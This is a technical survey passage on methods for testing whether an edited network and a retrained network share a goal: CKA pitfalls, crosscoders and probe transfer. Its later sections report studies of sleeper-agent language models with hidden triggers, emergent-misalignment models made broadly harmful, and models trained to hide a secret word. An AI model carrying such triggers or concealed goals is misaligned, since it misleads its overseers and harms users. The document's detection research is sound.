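This measure only makes sense if the networks share coordinates, which they roughly do when the retrained network is a fine-tuned copy of the original. If the retrained network was trained from scratch, its units are in an arbitrary order, so subtracting one mean from the other is meaningless unless one first fits a rotation between the layers.

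Averaging can also hide a real change. If an edit suppresses the cheese signal in the maze network, it changes activations at a different grid point in each maze, so the mean shift is small and spread over the whole grid. A small shift common to all mazes but unrelated to cheese could then dominate the cosine. Computing s separately for each cheese position would avoid this.

Interpreting a similarity score also requires knowing what value to expect by chance. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, but real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so unrelated changes may have a much higher cosine. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on an unrelated objective would give a fairer comparison.

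### Low scores for networks that compute the same function

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the input to the next layer. Suppose two networks have the same ten uncorrelated features of equal variance, but one amplifies the first feature in this way and the other amplifies the second. Their CKA is 208/10,009, or 0.02, even though every feature in one network has a counterpart in the other. The CKA is the same if each network instead has 100 copies of the feature it would have amplified, with the outgoing weights divided among the copies.

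Yamins and Nayebi accept this limitation in an appendix on CKA. They show that weakly aligned networks score 1 once one merges the duplicates, standardises the scales and discards the redundant features. It is hard to establish which features are redundant in a large network. Conversely, they note that a high linear CKA implies that a linear map can predict one layer's activations from the other's. But this is prediction of the total variance, so the map could still miss a small goal component.

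Irrelevant activity also lowers the score. If one network has ten components and the other has the same ten plus 990 unrelated ones of equal variance, CKA is √(10/1,000), or 0.1. Qian and Pehlevan faced this problem when they trained networks to be unlike a reference network. Training could have driven CKA or RSA arbitrarily close to zero by keeping the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the rest with noise. They therefore penalised how well a linear map could predict the reference network's activity from the new network's. In the example above, the larger network's activity predicts the smaller network's perfectly, but the smaller network's activity explains only 1% of the variance in the larger network's.

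This asymmetry is useful when an edit suppresses a goal but leaves the computations that served it running unused. A low CKA between the edited network and a retrained one could reflect either these leftover computations or a different way of pursuing the new goal. If a linear map predicts the retrained network's activations from the edited network's but not the reverse, leftover computations are the more likely explanation.

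Davari and colleagues showed that trained networks have this freedom in practice. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and took its activations for 10,000 images at the last layer before the output. They moved one class's activations further from the rest, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations dropped towards zero, although the same linear classifier could sort both sets with over 90% accuracy.

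In another experiment, they trained the classifier further to preserve its outputs while bringing the CKA between its layers to chosen values. The original classified 85.9% of test images correctly, compared with 85.5% for a version whose layers were all made as similar as possible and 85.4% for one whose layers were all made as dissimilar as possible. They also made the chart of layer-to-layer scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point. In one of the manipulated networks, training had pushed a group of images from a single class away from all the others. Their theorem describes this kind of movement, but the training objective didn't specify it.

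Those scores compare layers within one network. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports a test closer to comparing two networks. The researchers joined the first part of a trained network to its own second part through an added linear layer, which they trained to preserve accuracy while lowering CKA. CKA across this layer fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged. Pairs of different networks, after a linear map had matched their activations, averaged 0.92 for one architecture and 0.88 for another. So a network can score lower against a linearly transformed version of itself than against a different network.

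High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers scored high in both comparisons, although their filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification.

These cases don't make CKA useless. Several come from deliberate attempts to fool the score, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the transformations that cause trouble. They advise particular caution when the procedure that produced the networks is unknown or inconsistent. That warning applies directly to comparing an edited network with a retrained one, because the two are produced by different procedures.

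### Too few inputs

CKA as defined above is biased upwards if there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions. Each input's inner product with itself is large and positive in any network, so the diagonals of K and L are similar even if their other entries are not. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of unrelated random tables, which reduces to p/(p + n + 1) if both tables have p columns.

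The layer that Mini and colleagues studied in their maze network has 32,768 activations. Two unrelated random tables of that width would score about 0.99 with 200 mazes, and still 0.87 with 5,000. The inflation would be smaller for real activations because they are correlated, so their effective dimension roughly replaces p. Even so, a score of 0.95 from a few hundred mazes could be very weak evidence of similarity.

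Murphy and colleagues also compared image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity, and then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer belonged to the right images. The ordinary score barely changed. A debiased version fell to zero, as it should. This version sets the diagonals of the uncentred tables to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and replaces each sum in the CKA formula with

[Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (ΣK̃)(ΣL̃)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) · Σ kᵢlᵢ] / (n(n − 3)),

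where ΣK̃ and ΣL̃ are the totals of the tables and kᵢ and lᵢ the totals of their rows. The second and third terms do the work of centring. For unrelated networks the debiased score scatters around zero and can be negative.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the corrected score still underestimates similarity if one records only some of a layer's units. For two perfectly aligned layers with an effective dimension of 300, their formula predicts a score of about 0.40 instead of 1 when 200 units are sampled from each. They offer an estimator that corrects for this too. Neuroscientists have to sample units, but anyone with access to a network's weights can use the whole layer.

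A small bias remains even then, because CKA is a ratio. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. When samples are limited, they recommend the squared distance between the two centred tables, which does have one. The variance of that estimate shrinks as the two networks become more alike, which suits a comparison between an edited network and its original. However, the distance is sensitive to overall scale. The usual resampling method for error bars also becomes unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, so Xiong and colleagues suggest a permutation test instead.

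### Scoring an edited network

The choice of inputs probably matters more than the choice of score. For the maze networks, the inputs should be mazes that separate the two goals, like those with a decision square. The positions of both possible targets should vary as much as the game allows, because anything that stays constant across the inputs doesn't affect CKA. There must also be enough mazes for the score to be stable. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image networks stabilised at 10,000 images, while a version sensitive mainly to close neighbours needed 30,000.

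Each layer needs its own score. Layers before an activation edit score 1 against the original whatever the edit does. A constant steering vector also gives 1 at the edited layer, so only later layers can show a difference, and pooling all the layers would hide it. Within a layer, it helps to score a smaller set of components that other evidence connects with the goal, because replacing one component out of eleven lowers the score to 0.91, while replacing one out of 512 lowers it only to 0.998. Debiased CKA should be the default, reported with the shift cosine whenever the retrained network is a fine-tuned copy of the original.

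A raw CKA score means little without a baseline. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) remarks that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, and they can be badly misleading in comparisons of edited and retrained networks. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and these angles obey the triangle inequality. If the edited and retrained networks each score 0.99 against the original, each is about 8 degrees from it, so they are at most about 16 degrees from each other. Their mutual score must then be at least 0.96, even if the edit and the retraining changed entirely different things.

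The score between the edited and retrained networks should therefore appear next to the score between the original and retrained networks, computed on the same inputs and at the same layer. If the edit moved the network towards the retrained one, as measured by CKA, the edited network's score should be higher. Shuffling the inputs of one network gives the score expected without any real correspondence. A reference population of several retrained networks that differ only in random seed shows how high a score one could reasonably expect. If two retrained networks only reach 0.9 with each other, an edited network that scores 0.9 against them is as close to them as another retrained network would be.

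## Crosscoders: finding features that two networks share or lack

A similarity score measures how much two layers differ, but not how they differ. A crosscoder breaks the activations of both networks into a shared list of features and shows how strongly each feature is present in each network. It could in principle pick out a single goal component that CKA would miss among 511 others. However, the first crosscoders produced many false differences, and even improved ones can miss real differences.

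### How a crosscoder works

Single units rarely represent single concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can hold more features than it has units because each feature is a direction in activation space, and these directions can overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions in one network. It learns a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents, and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extended this method to several layers or several networks at once.

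Run an original and a retrained network on the same input, and record the activations h_O and h_R at one layer. The crosscoder first computes a single value for each latent j:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·h_O + e′ⱼ·h_R + cⱼ)

Here eⱼ and e′ⱼ are learned encoder directions and cⱼ is a learned constant. The latent fires if fⱼ is above zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds both networks' activations from these same values, using a separate decoder direction for each network:

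ĥ_O = Σ fⱼdⱼ + b_O and ĥ_R = Σ fⱼd′ⱼ + b_R

In the maze networks, for example, one latent might fire when the cheese is near the top left. The two networks would encode this fact along the latent's decoder directions, dⱼ and d′ⱼ. These directions could be completely different, so the networks don't need to share coordinates.

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over inputs:

‖h_O − ĥ_O‖² + ‖h_R − ĥ_R‖² + μ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

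The first two terms measure reconstruction error. The third, known as an L1 penalty, keeps the number of active latents small, and μ sets its weight. The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder directions, which encourages each latent to belong to only one network. If the lengths are 0.1 and 1, removing the short direction lowers their sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions stacked into one vector, removing the short one would lower that length only from 1.005 to 1.

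After training, the relative lengths sort the latents. One common score is

½ × (1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖dⱼ‖, ‖d′ⱼ‖)).

A latent with lengths 4 and 4 scores 0.5, and one with lengths 0.2 and 4 scores 0.975. Researchers typically treat scores of 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, scores below 0.1 as specific to the original network, and scores above 0.9 as specific to the retrained one.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of two language models, Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The latents fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand specific to each model. Most of these model-specific latents had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later observed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such latents tend to fire often and for several unrelated reasons.

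The two decoder directions of a shared latent were nearly always closely aligned, but in a few thousand cases their correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned network uses an old concept in a new way. A change of goal could take this form, so the angle between the two directions is worth reporting along with their lengths.

### Shared concepts that look specific to one network

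The three clusters are partly a product of the loss. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty makes a shared concept look specific to one model.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak but real decoder direction. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned network and 0.3 in the original. Suppose also that the latent's value is 1 whenever the concept is present, and that μ is 0.8. The best decoder length d for a concept of strength s minimises (s − d)² + 0.8d, which gives s − 0.4, or zero if that is negative. The decoder length is therefore 0.6 for the fine-tuned network and 0 for the original. The latent gets the maximum score of 1, the same score it would get if the original network lacked the concept.

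In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents, one for each network. If both decoder directions have length 1 and the latent's value is 2, a single shared latent has a sparsity penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 before multiplying by μ. Two separate latents, each with a direction in only one network, have a combined penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, which is also 4. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so using the shared latent does not lower the loss.

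To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent that appears specific to the fine-tuned network and find the multiple of its contribution, fⱼd′ⱼ, that best fits each network's activations. They divide the original network's multiple by the fine-tuned network's. The ratio should be near 0 if the concept is absent from the original and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are 0.3/0.6 and 1/0.6, so the ratio is 0.3.

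This method is called latent scaling. Applying it separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the original network's activations and to the reconstruction error shows whether a concept was shrunken or decoupled. A shrunken concept appears in the error, while a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction because other latents have captured it.

BatchTopK sparsity reduces both problems. It drops the L1 penalty and, during training, keeps only the n × k latent values in a batch of n inputs that are largest when weighted by the sum of each latent's decoder lengths. Without a penalty on decoder length, training no longer pushes weak directions to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept between two latents, because they would take up two of the n × k places where one would do.

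Minder and colleagues compared both types of crosscoder on five pairs of networks. They counted a latent that seemed specific to one network as false if its ratio exceeded 0.6.

| Fine-tuned network | L1: specific latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
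| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to count |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to count |

The last two rows are the most relevant to retraining on a new goal, because they involve narrower fine-tuning than turning a base model into a chat model. BatchTopK produced no false reports there, but it also found no specific latents at the usual cut-off. It has a known bias against specific latents. Minder and colleagues point out that it will select a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each network over a specific one that reduces it by 1.0 in one network.

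They also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added the fine-tuned network's version of selected latents to the original's activations, ran the result through the fine-tuned network's later layers, and compared the output with the fine-tuned network's own. For the first nine tokens of a response (a token is a word or part of one), the more specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6%. With L1, the score did not identify the latents that mattered.

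Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap for these early tokens and 59% over full responses. But over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. Failing to find a goal latent is therefore only weak evidence that two networks share a goal.

### Narrow changes

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version for fine-tuning that changes little in the activations but a lot in behaviour. It reserves 20% of the latents for features common to both networks, gives them a larger budget of active places, and adds a term to the loss:

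‖(h_R − h_O) − Σ fⱼ(d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖²

The sum covers only the other 80% of latents, so those latents have to predict the difference between the two networks' activations. A small difference contributes little to ordinary reconstruction error, but it is the whole target here. The researchers gave this term a weight of 0.005 because larger values made reconstruction worse.

The training text also helps reveal differences between the two networks. The original network answered 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned network answered another 100,000. Both networks then processed all the answers, so the crosscoder's training data included text in which the fine-tuned behaviour might appear. In two settings, the researchers left out the fine-tuning data, and the results were qualitatively unchanged.

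They tested it on ten fine-tuned language models. Two had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, one had learned to hint at a secret word without revealing it, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

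For each model, the researchers took the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned network and checked which text activated them and what effect steering with them had. Delta-Crosscoder found at least one working latent in all ten models. Another method that also designates shared latents did so in six. Ordinary BatchTopK did so in four models with a budget of 400 active latents. For a budget of 200, the paper reports both four and five.

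These are success rates at finding something real, although Kassem and colleagues call the failures false positives. They also report that in most settings only the top-ranked of the three latents affected behaviour, so many of the latents they selected had no measurable effect. As a control, they trained the crosscoder on two identical copies of a model, and the relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass. Two networks fine-tuned on the same objective with different seeds would be a better control, since they differ internally despite sharing an objective.

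In the emergent misalignment models, adding the fine-tuned network's latent to the original network made the original misbehave too. The original's later layers could already respond to this direction, although the network did not normally activate it. A latent specific to the retrained network may therefore reflect a new use of mechanisms the original already had.

### Reading the average difference directly

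A much simpler method does about as well on the same kinds of model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. Each average is the shift m_R − m_O from the discussion of CKA, computed at a single token position.

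They interpreted the shift by inserting a scaled copy of it into an unrelated prompt and checking which tokens the model then gave high probability. On average, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens, depending on the kind of model, related to the fine-tuning topic, even though the web text did not. Using the shift as a steering vector also produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

An AI agent then tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With these readings and five questions to the models, it identified the broad objective in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 questions but no readings. For detailed descriptions, the success rates were 30% and 1%. In Kassem and colleagues' rough comparison, Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as this method on false facts and emergent misalignment, equally well on the secret word, and worse on the fondness for cats.

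However, the method may mostly detect a side effect of narrow training. If every training example concerns cake, a network can reduce its loss by representing cake all the time. When the researchers replaced the component along the shift with the original model's value, the fine-tuned models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the trace. With equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer identify the objective reliably. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

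This could mislead a comparison of goals. A network edited with a constant steering vector always has such a shift, while one retrained on varied data may have almost none, even if it pursues the same goal. The two would then differ mainly because of the variety of the training data.

### Networks trained from scratch

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the standard crosscoder can also make the opposite error, overestimating how much two networks share when their activations differ substantially. The paper compared two independently trained language models, an ordinary one and one that routes each input through only some of its weights. A network retrained from scratch could thus appear to have more in common with an edited one than it does.

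*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the crosscoder's dictionary in advance into latents for network A only, latents for network B only, and shared latents. A latent reserved for A has no decoder direction in B, so training to reduce reconstruction error in B cannot turn it into a shared latent. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one network, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder but usually reported more false ones.

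They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two language models with different architectures. They found a Qwen latent that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. The Qwen latent appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random seed or the share of reserved latents, and the Llama latent appeared in four. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

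Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested latents without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one network's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and had a language model judge whether steering had the same effect in both networks. If it did not, the latent was probably exclusive to one network. They stress that exclusivity applies to the representation, not the concept, since Llama may still have accurate information about the Party's positions. Similarly, an exclusive goal latent in a retrained maze network would show only that the edited network doesn't encode the goal along a corresponding direction, not that it lacks the goal.

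### One crosscoder for three networks

A crosscoder can take any number of networks, as Lindsey and colleagues note. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders jointly on several checkpoints of a language model's pretraining. This suggests approaching the main question here by training one crosscoder on the original, edited and retrained networks together. The application to edited networks is a proposal, and the interpretations below are untested.

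Each latent then has three decoder lengths, which can be expressed as shares of their total. If the latent tracks a possible goal, such as the position of the cheese or the route to the corner, the main patterns would be:

| Share of decoder length (original, edited, retrained) | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0, ½, ½ | New goal shared by the edited and retrained networks |
| ½, ½, 0 | Old goal that survives the edit but not the retraining |
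| 0, 1, 0 | Feature produced only by the edit |
| 0, 0, 1 | Feature of retraining that the edit did not reproduce |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Feature present in all three, perhaps used differently |

The pattern alone would not show that a latent is part of a goal representation, because the latent also has to affect the choice of action. To test this, researchers would need to remove it from each network and see whether behaviour changes. A cheese latent that survives but no longer affects any move is a leftover computation. Removing a latent should have a similar effect in the edited and retrained networks if it is to count as a shared new goal.

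The closest precedent suggests that most latents would fall into the last row. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on three language models at once: a student, the same student after training, and its teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes answers and learns from the teacher's scores for each token. In three such experiments, no latent belonged mainly to the trained student. The firing rates of between 98.2% and 99.6% of the frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. With one of the teachers, a latent for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, close to the teacher's 34% reduction.

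Decoder lengths cannot show such changes in use, and neither can the ordinary code, which has one value per latent shared by all the networks. To see which latents each student uses, Yu and colleagues fill both student slots with that student's activations, keep the teacher's activations in place, and record which latents fire. When the teacher has the same layer width as the students, they fill all three slots with its activations to see which latents it uses. The same method could work for a maze network, its edited version and a fine-tuned copy.

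They also compared two ways of changing the same student, distillation and training on answers the teacher had written, which is close to comparing an edit with retraining. For each latent, they computed the logarithm of its firing rate after each change divided by its rate before. Training on the teacher's answers moved the latents 0.46 times as far as distillation did along the direction of distillation's changes, compared with −0.03 times for a random change. But 56% of the total squared change from training on the answers lay outside that direction, even after they set aside one extreme latent. The cosine between the two sets of changes is therefore about 0.66.

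Adding the second method's latent changes to a student trained only by distillation raised its average score on mathematics problems from 18.6% to 21.3%. Removing them from a student trained with both methods lowered its score from 21.9% to 19.2%. Shuffling the changes among latents removed the benefit. The equivalent test for an edit would be to impose the retrained network's latent changes on the original network and see whether it then behaves like the edited one.

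Training a crosscoder on three networks strengthens its bias towards shared latents, because a latent that reduces the error by 0.5 in each network reduces the total error more than one that reduces it by 1.0 in the edited network alone. Edit-only features are therefore especially easy to miss. Reserving some latents for each of the seven possible combinations of networks might help, though it would also produce more false reports. Researchers should also train several crosscoders with different seeds, and repeat the analysis with a second retrained network in place of the edited one to see how many latents appear specific to one network even when both learned the target objective by training.

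### Why a constant steering vector leaves no latent

This method has a blind spot for the simplest kind of edit. If the edit adds the same steering vector v on every input, then h_E = h_O + v at the edited layer. Suppose the crosscoder already reconstructs the original as Σ fⱼdⱼ + b_O. It can reconstruct the edited network just as well with the same decoder directions and b_E = b_O + v, because

h_E − ĥ_E = (h_O + v) − (Σ fⱼdⱼ + b_O + v) = h_O − ĥ_O.

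The vector also adds a constant to the input of each latent's ReLU, but the encoder's constant cⱼ can cancel it. Neither kind of constant counts toward the L1 penalty or the BatchTopK limit. A latent that fires on every input and has a decoder direction only in the edited network could represent the vector instead. But it would add μ times the length of v to the loss on every input under the L1 penalty, or take up one of the active places each time under BatchTopK, without improving the reconstruction.

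A well-trained crosscoder should therefore give each latent the same decoder length in the original and edited networks, however much the vector changes behaviour. The edit appears only in b_E − b_O, which equals v in this solution. Centring each network's activations beforehand would remove even that difference.

Researchers should therefore report the decoder constants, or compare the mean shifts directly, and also train the crosscoder on later layers, where the network's non-linear functions have turned the constant shift into input-dependent changes that latents can represent. An edit that adds the vector only on some inputs can produce a latent at the edited layer itself. Delta-Crosscoder might behave differently, because its published equations include no decoder constants. As written, it could represent a constant shift only through its latents, and the added loss term would favor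 this.

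## Probe transfer and exchanging activations between networks

Similarity scores and crosscoders compare everything a layer encodes, and the goal may be a tiny part of that. A probe narrows the comparison to one variable, such as the position of the square a network is heading for. If a probe trained on the retrained network also works on the edited one, the two networks encode that variable along similar directions. However, probes often transfer between networks that differ in important ways, and they can fail to transfer between networks that compute the same thing. A more demanding test is to copy activations from one network into the other and check whether the second network's behaviour changes to match.

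### The transfer test

A linear probe gives each activation vector h a score, w·h + b. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high when the variable has one value (positive examples) and low when it has another (negative examples). The usual measure of success is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

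To compare two maze networks, researchers would run both on the same mazes, record the activations at the same layer, train a probe on the retrained network and apply it unchanged to the edited one. They would need several other results to interpret the outcome:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Edited | Main comparison |
| Edited | Retrained | Same comparison in reverse |
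| Each network | Same network, new mazes | The best a probe of this kind can do there |
| Retrained | Another retrained network | Normal variation between valid networks |
| Retrained | Original | Transfer that owes nothing to the edit |

An AUC of 0.7 for a transferred probe is a poor result if a probe trained on the edited network reaches 0.95, but nothing was lost in the transfer if that probe also reaches 0.7. As with similarity scores, the comparison with the original network matters most when the retrained network was fine-tuned from it.

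The studies of goals and plans described below trained and tested each probe on the same network, while the studies of transfer examined variables other than goals and plans. The closest work on edited networks applies truth probes to implanted facts.

### What the probe should read

Like CKA, a probe can only detect what varies between inputs, so it cannot detect a fixed goal such as seeking the corner. It may be able to detect the position of the current target, the distance to it and the planned route.

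Arghal and colleagues recovered all three from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigated a grid to a goal square. They trained probes to identify what was on a given square from its coordinates and the model's activations at the end of the prompt. On 11 × 11 grids, a small non-linear probe correctly identified 75.7% of squares, while a linear one identified only 39.1%. Depending on grid size, the non-linear probe correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal squares, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too. Its top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two steps from the true goal.

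Another probe estimated the number of steps to the goal with an average error of about three. A plan decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once, so it could not infer later moves from its earlier predictions. Using activations from before the model's written reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With activations from after the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. Researchers comparing two such models would therefore have to probe both at the same stage.

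The amount of training also affects probe accuracy. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probed a model that had learned to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing unlabelled subgoals in a grid world. Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards, averaged over ten random seeds. Accuracy fell for models trained beyond 100,000 steps. Two networks could therefore differ in how accurately probes identify their goals just because one had trained for longer.

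The clearest evidence on plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network whose activations form a grid matching the 8 × 8 board. For each square, linear probes were trained to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes received only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, but did far better than probes given the raw board, which helps rule out the possibility that they were computing the route themselves.

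They then used the same probes to change the network's behavior. Each probe has a weight vector for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never", and they added these vectors to the activations at chosen squares. In 200 levels with a short and a long route, they added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 27.8% to 33.7% for random vectors of similar length. In another 200 levels, the same method made the agent push a box along the longer route in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for random vectors.

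These probes detect plans, though, and the goal in Sokoban is always the same. An agent seeking cheese could use the same code for "leave this square upwards" as one seeking the corner. If such a probe transferred between an edited and a retrained network, it would show that the two share some planning machinery, which the original network might also have.

A better variable to probe for would be the position of the object the network is pursuing, in mazes that also contain an object it ignores. Suppose both networks should go to a red cross and ignore a blue circle. Researchers could train one probe for the cross's position and another for the circle's. If both probes transfer equally well, the networks may share only the ability to recognise objects. Evidence about the goal would require a measure that treats the cross differently from the circle, such as a probe for whichever object the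 network is heading towards, trained in mazes where the original network sometimes goes to the cross and sometimes to the circle.

### Transfer despite a real difference

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows how much a representation can change without affecting a probe. For each of four base language models, Tsatsos trained a probe to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones containing similar alarming words. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two fine-tuned successors of its base model. One was a chat model, and the other was a distilled model, which here means one trained on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger reasoning model.

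The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probe's AUC started at 0.88 to 0.93 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Simple geometry explains why the losses can be so small. Suppose the positive and negative examples form two round clouds with equal noise in every direction, and their centres are d standard deviations apart. The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

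AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the line between the centres rotates by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the probe still picks up d cos θ of the separation, while the noise it sees stays the same. For a separation of 3:

| Rotation | Separation along the probe | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| 17° | 2.87 | 0.98 |
| 35° | 2.46 | 0.96 |
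| 60° | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A transferred probe can therefore have a high AUC whether the direction stayed the same or rotated by 30 degrees. The measured losses in separation were often smaller than the angles alone predicted. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that the models' own probes achieved, compared with a predicted 82% to 86%. Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory because it rests on only four model families.

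Researchers should report the angle as well as the AUC, but a large angle does not necessarily mean that this particular variable changed. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and found that they rotated by comparable amounts under distillation. The equivalent control for an edited maze network would be to measure how far a direction for something like the position of a wall rotates.

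A steering vector v that is added on every input shifts every probe score at that layer by the same amount, w·v, where w is the probe's weight vector. The ranking of the examples does not change, so the AUC is the same on the edited network as on the original. The probe's yes-or-no answers can still change. If the mean scores of the two classes are 3 standard deviations apart and the threshold is halfway between them, the probe classifies 93% of examples correctly. If the edit then raises every score by 3 standard deviations, the probe classifies nearly every example as positive, and its accuracy on balanced data falls to 53%.

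Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a probe's false positive rate. In the base models, Tsatsos's probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. In the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the same requests, although the AUC hardly changed. Any test of an edit should therefore report accuracy at a fixed threshold alongside AUC.

Probe transfer is also informative only if the retrained network has changed enough. Tsatsos tried a further set of successors trained by reinforcement learning, whose activations had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002 on these models, and Tsatsos left them out of the main study because transfer to a nearly unchanged network doesn't show whether a probe survives change. Comparing a small edit with a light fine-tune would have the same problem.

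Tsatsos also cites a result more closely related to goals, from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). They studied "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, and detected the trigger from a direction in the activations. These directions transferred between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not across base models. The directions indicated whether a model was about to misbehave, but did not identify its goal. Still, shared ancestry predicted transfer better than a shared goal did, and an edited network and a fine-tuned one always share ancestry.

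### Failure between compatible networks

If the retrained network started from random weights, a probe trained on one network can fail on the other because their units are in a different order, even if the networks are otherwise identical.

Relative representations avoid this by describing each input through its relation to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, run every model on the same anchors a₁, …, a_k and replace the activation h(x) with the list of angles

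arccos( h(x)·h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) ), for i = 1, …, k.

Rotating all of a network's activations doesn't change these angles, and the list has k entries however wide the network is. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to decide which layers correspond.

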